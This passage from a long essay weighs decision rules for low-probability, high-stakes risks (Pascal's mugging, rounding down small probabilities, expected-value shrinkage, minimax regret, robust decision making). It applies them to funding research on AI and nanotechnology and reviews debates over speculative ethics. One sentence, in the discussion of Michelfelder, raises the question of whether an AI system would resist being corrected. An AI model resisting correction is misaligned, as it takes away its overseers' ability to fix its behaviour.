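In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed the simpler solution of treating very small probabilities as zero before calculating expected value. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, so in Pascal's place he would keep his wallet. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle which is right.

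Monton's main argument is that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well if you make the same kind of bet often enough, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people make decisions about their own lives. He argues that moral decisions are different because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed.

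Monton's rule also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who applied the rule to each would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but the repaired rule is still timid.

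Petra Kosonen raises a more practical objection in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute. She imagines an asteroid that many separate defence systems could try to shoot down. If there are three million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, together they have a 95% chance of stopping it. But if each operator rounds one in a million down to zero, nobody fires. Anyone who ignores small probabilities therefore has to decide whether to apply the threshold to one person's action or to everyone's actions together.

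Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports ignoring very small probabilities, while accepting that this can mean missing outcomes that matter. The case is strongest for probabilities like the one in Pascal's mugging. Pascal cannot know whether the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁶, and at 10⁻²⁶ the offer would be worthless.

### How large are the stakes?

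Some arguments for reducing existential risk multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad thinks this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put the current figure at 15–20%. From that level, the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low.

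If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity will survive only four more complete centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on). With ten billion people per century, that is 40 billion future lives. If humanity instead survives for a million years, there will be 100 trillion.

Thorstad shows how much this matters with a published estimate for biosecurity, in which spending $250 billion reduces the risk of biological extinction by 1%. The most favourable version put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% background risk per century and assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in the current century, the cost rose to $250–1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

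The future population may also be much smaller than the planet could support. Demographers quoted by Thorstad expect that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe that kills everyone.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. If this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are much safer, surviving it could lead to a very long future. Thorstad mostly leaves this possibility aside. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a small chance of them dominates the calculation. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions 10⁵² people, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of that many is still an expected 10⁴⁰ lives. But this reasoning relies on a tiny probability of a vast number, as Pascal's did, so Thorstad's corrections make the argument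 for huge stakes more dependent on fanaticism.

### Is planning for either technology a mugging?

The chance of either technology arriving is not tiny. Even the lowest of the earlier estimates, 0.1% for advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without help from AI, is ten times Buffon's threshold.

The chance that one project prevents a catastrophe is much smaller. The invented figures used earlier for $5 million of research put it at 80% × 5% × 0.001%, or one in 2.5 million, for AI, and 2% × 5% × 0.1%, or one in a million, for nanotechnology. Buffon would have ignored both chances, but Monton would not, since a chance of one in a million is ten billion times the chance that the mugger's magic is real.

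Justifying the research at these probabilities also doesn't require astronomical stakes. Suppose the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people alive today, and ignore everyone who might be born later. The AI project would then save 3,200 lives in expectation, at about $1,600 each, and the nanotechnology project would save 8,000, at $625 each. According to Thorstad, the best global health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. If the research were 100 times less effective than assumed, the cost per life would be about $160,000 for the AI project and $62,500 for the nanotechnology project. Donors would then do more good by funding bednets, but US government agencies routinely value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

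People often act on chances this small without feeling exploited. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that a voter in one of the closest states had about a one in ten million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Seatbelts are another popular example, since a single drive is very unlikely to end in a fatal crash. But *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so people may wear a seatbelt as a general policy against that larger risk. The example therefore doesn't show that a single one-in-a-million chance can justify a large sacrifice.

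Safety research is also more like a policy than a single bet. If the whole AI safety field removed a tenth of the risk, its chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 80% × 5% × 10%, or 1 in 250, which is above every threshold mentioned here. If the few people working on nanotechnology removed 1% of the risk, their chance would be 1 in 100,000. The case for working on nanotechnology risk is therefore closer to a Pascal's mugging than the case for AI safety is, but it is still far from one.

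Someone can still turn an argument about existential risk into a Pascal's mugging by making the stakes large enough. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the extremely small chance that an everyday action could affect it. A funder should be suspicious of any proposal that would be worth its cost only with 10⁵² future people. The weak point in our example is the share of the risk that research removes, rather than the size of the probability, because nobody can defend a figure for that share.

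### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, addressed this problem in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Someone who reads an estimate that a grant will do a hundred times as much good as usual should ask which is more likely, a grant that good or a mistake in the estimate. Karnofsky therefore combines the estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before seeing it. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, and the prior is centred on zero, then

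adjusted value = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + estimate variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the possible values are. The less reliable the estimate, the larger its variance and the closer the adjusted value is to zero.

The earlier illustration gave an expected benefit of $40 million for the AI project and $100 million for the nanotechnology project. We can treat these as benefits beyond what the funder's money usually achieves, so a typical grant scores zero. Suppose the standard deviation across grants is $10 million, giving a prior variance of 100. The AI estimate might have a standard deviation of $20 million, since researchers can test some of its assumptions. Its adjusted value is then 40 × 100/(100 + 400), or $8 million. If the nanotechnology estimate has a standard deviation of $100 million, its adjusted value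 is 100 × 100/(100 + 10,000), or about $1 million. After adjustment, the nanotechnology project's expected benefit falls from two and a half times the AI project's to about one-eighth of it.

The formula also deals with muggers, because beyond a certain point, promising a larger benefit lowers its adjusted value. If the uncertainty in each estimate is as large as the estimate itself, a claimed benefit of $10 million has an adjusted value of $5 million, but a claim of $100 million falls to $1 million and a claim of $1 billion to $100,000.

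But this result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million gives a grant worth $100 million a chance of less than one in 10²², which is far too low because some grants are many times better than others. A funder who used this prior would have dismissed some of the best opportunities in history.

A funder might more realistically apply the bell curve to orders of magnitude. Suppose the typical grant returns its cost, and both the prior and the error in the estimate have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). An estimate of 100 times the cost is two orders of magnitude above typical. The formula halves this to one, so the median estimate becomes ten times the cost. Karnofsky was right that rough estimates deserve less weight, but deciding how much less requires another judgement that nobody can fully defend.

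### Using a range of probabilities

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to insist on a single probability. Someone with *imprecise credences* uses a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 5% for early nanotechnology, and treats none of them as the right one. They choose an option if it is best for every probability in the set, and reject it if it is worse than some alternative for every one.

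A range of probabilities can be enough to make part of a decision. In the earlier example of a $50 million programme, monitoring was better than acting immediately whenever the chance of early arrival was below about 7%. The whole range is below that threshold, so the funder can reject the full programme without choosing a single probability.

The range doesn't settle whether to monitor or do nothing, because doing nothing is better at 0.1% and monitoring is better at 5%. A permissive rule allows either choice. Under a cautious rule, the funder compares the lowest expected value of each option and does nothing, because doing nothing can't lose money.

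The philosopher Adam Elga showed how imprecise credences can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's credence in an event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some credence in that range, so the permissive rule lets the person decline the first and then the second. A funder who judges research projects one at a time could make the same mistake.

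### Three plans and three futures

Other rules don't use probabilities. The next table gives invented net benefits, in millions of dollars, for three plans for spending $10 million on research. The third plan pays for the kind of general resilience Kapoor and colleagues want, which would also help in an ordinary pandemic.

| Plan | Neither technology | AI only | AI, then nanotechnology | Largest regret | Expected value |
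|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI safety | −10 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 72 |
| Four-fifths AI safety, one-fifth nanotechnology | −10 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 66.5 |
| General resilience | 5 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 34 |

The last column assumes a 20% chance of neither technology, a 70% chance of AI only, and a 10% chance of AI followed by nanotechnology. With these probabilities, spending everything on AI safety is the best plan. It remains better than the split plan unless the chance of nanotechnology following AI is more than 23%, which is above the 5–20% range implied earlier. Resilience is the best plan only if the chance of AI is below roughly a quarter.

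A very cautious funder could choose resilience, which has the best worst case because it is the only plan that never loses money. This funder would give up $60 million in the most likely future to avoid losing $10 million in a less likely one.

A funder using *minimax regret* compares each plan with the best plan for each possible future. The shortfall is the plan's regret in that future. If AI arrives and nanotechnology follows, the AI safety plan earns $40 million and the split plan, which is best in that future, earns $90 million, so the AI safety plan has a regret of $50 million. The funder picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the split plan.

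The split plan is good insurance, but minimax regret doesn't factor in how likely anyone is to need it. The funder would make the same choice if nanotechnology had a one in a billion chance of following AI. In Pascal's mugging, someone using minimax regret would hand over a wallet worth one happy day for a promise of three, because refusing risks a regret of two days and paying risks a regret of one. This is more extreme than fanaticism, since a fanatic still requires a bigger prize when the chance is smaller.

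Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose somebody proposes research on pensions in the 2080s, worth $60 million if neither technology arrives and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is $100 million, so it is not chosen. But adding it raises the largest regret of both plans that include AI safety to $70 million, so resilience is now chosen because its largest regret is only $60 million.

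*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is more practical. Analysts start with a plan and test it on a computer against thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it performs badly, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

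In the table, the AI safety plan does badly only if nanotechnology follows AI. A funder could therefore spend nearly everything on AI safety, keep a small team watching nanotechnology, and move money if warning signs appear. If this plan earned −$10 million, $98 million and $75 million in the three futures, its expected value would be $74 million, slightly more than that of AI safety alone. Its largest regret would be $15 million, as low as the split plan's. Robust decision making, minimax regret and expected value all favor this plan because the monitoring costs so little. They favor different plans when protection against an unlikely future is expensive, as in the plan that gives a fifth of the budget to nanotechnology.

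Robust decision making may depend on probabilities more than it seems to. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* considers whether the method seems reasonable only because people implicitly rely on judgements about what is likely. No analyst would include a future in which the mugger has magical powers, and the obvious reason is that it is too improbable.

### What the 2026 review advises

Sarma and colleagues, who also work at RAND, apply similar ideas in their April 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence. They advise governments to stop debating exact probabilities and prepare for a range of futures that are plausible and serious. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

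The review gives arguments for and against planning around early arrival. If advanced AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it comes in 2050, the only cost of having prepared seems to be some early investment in expertise and testing. But Sarma and colleagues warn that bad regulation also does harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

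They therefore divide policies by how much each depends on when the technology arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums are useful whenever it arrives, so governments should invest in them now. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AI is coming soon, and people who propose them should state that assumption and set a time to reconsider.

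Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. For these measures, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but governments need to build the system for delivering it before those effects appear.

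The review suggests specific signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Yet Sarma and colleagues advise against having such signs trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. This weakens any plan to watch first and act later, including the one for nanotechnology, because a warning sign is useless if everyone can explain it away. A funder could reduce the problem by deciding in advance who has to meet, and how soon, when a sign appears, while leaving the response open.

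Most of this advice would also follow from expected value, because expertise and testing cost little compared with the possible harm. The security measures differ most clearly from expected-value reasoning, because planning for the earliest plausible date gives that date more weight than its probability alone would justify. An expected-value calculation could still support the same choice if being late is much worse than being early, as Sarma and colleagues believe it is for dangerous capabilities.

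They admit that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should start immediately on whatever they can finish quickly. By November, METR's findings about Anthropic and the forecasts that followed had made that advice more urgent.

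## Is planning for speculative technology a mistake in itself?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for plausible and serious AI futures without first agreeing on how likely they are. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that such preparation often begins with faulty reasoning and distracts people from technology that is already changing lives. His main target was the debate about "human enhancement", such as brain implants and unlimited lifespans, but he also used molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence as examples.

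### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann objects to arguments that start with something that might become possible and end with something people must do now. One example is that if molecular manufacturing could be achieved within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. Another is that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", because a mere possibility in the first half of the sentence becomes a duty in the second.

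If there is a 2% chance of a nanofactory by 2040, and a nanofactory would make a new economic system necessary, then the chance of needing that system by 2040 because of nanofactories is also 2%. Someone who treats the need as certain overstates its probability fiftyfold.

His most extreme example is ageing. We can reasonably say that if doctors could stop it, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but that doesn't justify accusing people of complicity in murder because they doubt that the research will succeed.

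Nordmann also thinks people use trends to hide the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, at this rate they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was therefore too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann was right that such devices don't read thoughts, since they detect the brain's signals for moving the mouth.

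Nordmann was less fair to Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann took Bostrom to be inferring even odds from uncertainty, and compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom only concluded that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years, and a 10% chance would have been enough to justify that.

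Nordmann sees the response to global warming as an example of how planning should work. People first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarks that nobody is calling for an ethics of life under water.

### What people could have studied instead

Nordmann's second complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and people should not waste it on "incredible futures". Ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, but paid less attention to deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremors or severe depression. This treatment already alters patients' moods as well as their movements. He also thought molecular manufacturing was drawing attention away from new materials, although hardly any 20th-century technology had mattered more than materials such as plastics.

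Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, turned this into an argument about how researchers use their time. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. Six years later there were more than 100 papers and reports on the subject, most of which Nordmann and Rip considered too futuristic. One book's editors had defended such work by suggesting that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the other questions people could have studied in the same time, such as how remote monitoring will change the relationship between patients and doctors.

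They also thought ethicists made speculative technologies seem more credible by taking them seriously, and noted that the most visionary promoters were the first to ask for ethical discussion. Fears about the distant future could then harm ordinary research. Drexler himself complained in 2004 that fears of grey goo were interfering with current work.

Richard Jones wrote a sympathetic account of a talk by Nordmann in *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He added that some of the people most prone to arguing this way have a strong intellectual or emotional stake in the future they describe. Such a stake is a reason to check their claims but not evidence that the claims are false, and nanoscientists who feared for their reputations had a stake too.

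One recommendation Jones relayed was for a national academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. A US National Research Council committee came close to doing this in 2006 but reached no verdict. This is a problem for Nordmann's approach, because someone can ask for a reality check and learn only that nobody knows.

The argument about scarcity also holds only if speculation takes time away from better work, which it sometimes does. But many people who worry about superintelligence are programmers or mathematicians who would never have studied deep-brain stimulation. In nanotechnology, any distraction seems to have been temporary, since specialists moved on to practical questions such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

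### The replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, summarise her argument (this is Gareth Jones, a bioethics researcher in New Zealand, not the physicist). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some speculative possibilities would be extremely good or extremely bad.
2. We should work out which are which, so that we can pursue the good ones and avoid the bad ones, and this requires ethical judgement.
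3. We should therefore consider the ethics of future possibilities, including some unlikely ones.

Roache compares planning for speculative technology to searching for a child trapped in a cave. Rescuers go in even if they will probably fail, because a life is worth so much. She concedes that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time.

King and colleagues object that there are infinitely many possibilities and the argument gives no way to choose which to consider. If children were trapped in several caves and there were too few rescuers, it would be sensible to start where success was most likely. But this example has one child in each cave, so the caves differ only in the chance of success. If one cave held a hundred children, a 2% chance of saving them all would save two on average, which is more than the one child saved by a certain rescue elsewhere.

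King and colleagues have a better objection to people who rely on severity alone. A chemist who makes a new compound may have some non-zero chance of destroying the ozone layer, but it would be ridiculous to ban all chemistry for that reason. They still admit that ethicists who considered only current and imminent problems could leave people unprepared for serious harm. They would normally give current problems priority, but allow exceptions. The two sides then differ mainly over how to weigh the probability of harm against its severity, a judgment funders also make when they compare projects.

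The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts more of the criticism. He thinks speculation has a place, but only if people make clear what they know and what they are assuming. He also insists that it can never count as applied ethics, which deals with practical questions. It belongs to what he calls explorative philosophy, which examines what visions of the future mean and what they assume about human beings. For example, someone assessing a nanofactory might separate the well-supported calculation of thermal motion from the less certain claims about speed, and both from the assumption that cheap production would bring abundance for everyone.

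An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, finds extreme examples easier to justify when philosophers are testing moral principles than when they are giving practical advice.

This is a sensible rule for detailed recommendations. Nobody in 2026 knows enough about nanofactories to write a safety code for them. But some practical decisions have to be made before anyone knows that much, with or without advice, such as whether to pay someone to monitor the field or whether to publish a design that could be dangerous.

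Michelfelder, in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), drew on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can help in three ways. It can bring out overlooked values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. For example, early writing about superintelligence raised the question of whether an AI system would resist being corrected, which the owner of a spam filter had no reason to ask in 2007 but AI companies now have to ask about their own models. Michelfelder's claim is modest, since speculation can help in all three ways without deserving much time.

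By 2025, much of the disagreement had narrowed. In *From Nano to Quantum*, a review of the dispute and its lessons for quantum technology, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) point out that Nordmann and Rip also accept that ethics has to speculate. The remaining question is how to do it well. Shelley-Egan and De Jong describe one way it was done badly in nanotechnology, where everyone was invited to share their concerns in an open-ended conversation, but no decision followed that required anyone to give anything up.

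### How the two examples turned out

Superintelligence still doesn't exist, but planning for it is no longer fringe. Bostrom's request that people consider human-level AI by 2050 now looks very cautious. By contrast, no government has needed a plan for global abundance from molecular manufacturing, and the few people who studied how to control nanofactories have had nothing to apply their ideas to.

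Advanced nanotechnology and superintelligence were both introduced with the same kind of argument, that the technology seemed possible and would matter enormously if it arrived. Because the argument fit both equally well, nobody could have used it to tell which would become urgent. Nordmann was right to that extent, but he was wrong to suggest that such futures could safely be left alone until they became more credible, because planning for AI would then have started much later.

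It is harder to say how much good the early start did. It supplied some of the basic concepts and some people who were already thinking about the problem when money became available. But it may also have done harm in the way Nordmann and Rip feared. Warning people about a powerful technology can make them want to build it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, though nobody can know whether they would have started the company anyway.

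### Could anyone have told them apart?

Nordmann suggested recognising reasonable extrapolations by whether they underpin research that someone is already funding, without judging the scenarios themselves. This test is better for deciding what deserves scrutiny than for predicting what will happen. By 2019, when CBN's $220 million project was under way, both technologies passed it.

Three other signs might have been more informative.

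| Sign | AI | Advanced nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable progress | By 2007, computers had beaten the world chess champion and driven cars through a desert; image recognition improved rapidly from 2012 | Little improvement in moving single atoms between 1989 and 2007 |
| Money for the goal itself | Little in 2007; in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a company that openly aimed at general AI | Little in 2007 or 2015, despite large budgets for nanomaterials |
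| Commercial returns from early steps | Search, translation and spam filters | Almost none on the hard route; drugs and enzymes on the soft route |

In 2007 these signs were easy to misread. Chess programs could only play chess, so their success was poor evidence about general intelligence. Governments were spending heavily on "nanotechnology", and someone who looked only at the label could have concluded that nanofactories were closer than superintelligence. Following Nordmann and Rip's advice to distinguish nanotechnology in general from particular nanotechnologies would have prevented that mistake.

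Commercial returns were probably the best of the three. A slightly better translation program earns money straight away, so a company can use that money to pay for the next improvement. A microscope that places 18 carbon atoms has no comparable customers, and its backers have to keep paying until the machinery can make something useful. This difference was visible in 2007, and also suggested that the soft route to nanotechnology had better prospects than the hard one.

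Even weak signs can separate two cases when they all point the same way. Suppose each technology starts with a 10% chance of becoming urgent within 20 years, and each sign doubles the odds if present and halves them if absent. If the signs are independent, a technology with all three rises to 47% and one with none falls to 1.4%. But progress attracts money, and sales bring in more, so the signs overlap a lot. If all three together count as only one independent sign, the figures are 18% and 5%.

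By 2015, Open Philanthropy had found specific AI projects it might fund, which it had struggled to do for APM. Its APM investigation that year found little explicit attention to the subject in universities. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, invited academics to apply for AI safety grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes these as the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy considered adding money so that good proposals wouldn't go unfunded. Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, later wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his view of the importance of AI risk had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years.

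So a careful observer could have distinguished the two cases only weakly in 2007, but fairly well by 2015. The equal estimates from the 2008 Oxford conference suggest that few people distinguished them at the time.

### The danger of hindsight

Signs that fit are easy to find once the outcome is known, so they need testing on other cases, such as genetic medicine. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US genome institute, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 whose doctor would use a set of genetic tests to choose preventive drugs. The field had measurable progress, plenty of money and products to sell, but King and colleagues found that medicine had not reached this point by 2010. These signs can be evidence that a field is advancing, but not that it will reach a particular goal by a particular date.

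The case also counts against Nordmann, because it suggests that planning can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers and insurers should be able to use genetic information. King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, think this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws even though the expected dates were wrong.

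Confident claims that something is impossible have also been wrong. In 1984, two biologists reported in *Science* that they had been unable to clone mice by transferring cell nuclei, and many took this to mean that cloning mammals was impossible. The cloned sheep Dolly was born twelve years later.

Choosing superintelligence as the test case relies on hindsight, because people remember the speculation that became important. Nordmann's list is a fairer sample. Machines that act on their own have become a serious legal and political problem. Tests that reveal diseases doctors can't treat were already a problem and still are. The privacy of brain data has attracted some attention, and Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain data, although Nordmann could answer that passing a law doesn't prove it was needed. Molecular manufacturing and unlimited lifespans remain speculative. That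 is a respectable record for a list he chose to illustrate bad reasoning, but five examples can't establish how often speculation is worthwhile.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a bet was sensible. If one person in 2007 had given AI a 10% chance of becoming urgent by 2026 and another had given it 1%, AI becoming urgent would favour the first estimate by a factor of ten. It would favour an estimate of 30% over both, but that wouldn't show that 30% was the right estimate in 2007.

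The absence of a nanofactory counts even less against the people who planned for one. Someone who accepted Snodin's median date of 2110 would not have expected one by now. Planning for nanofactories has also taken little effort, because so few people have worked on it. It would have been a mistake if those people had clearly had more useful work to do, or if they had refused to say what evidence would make them stop.
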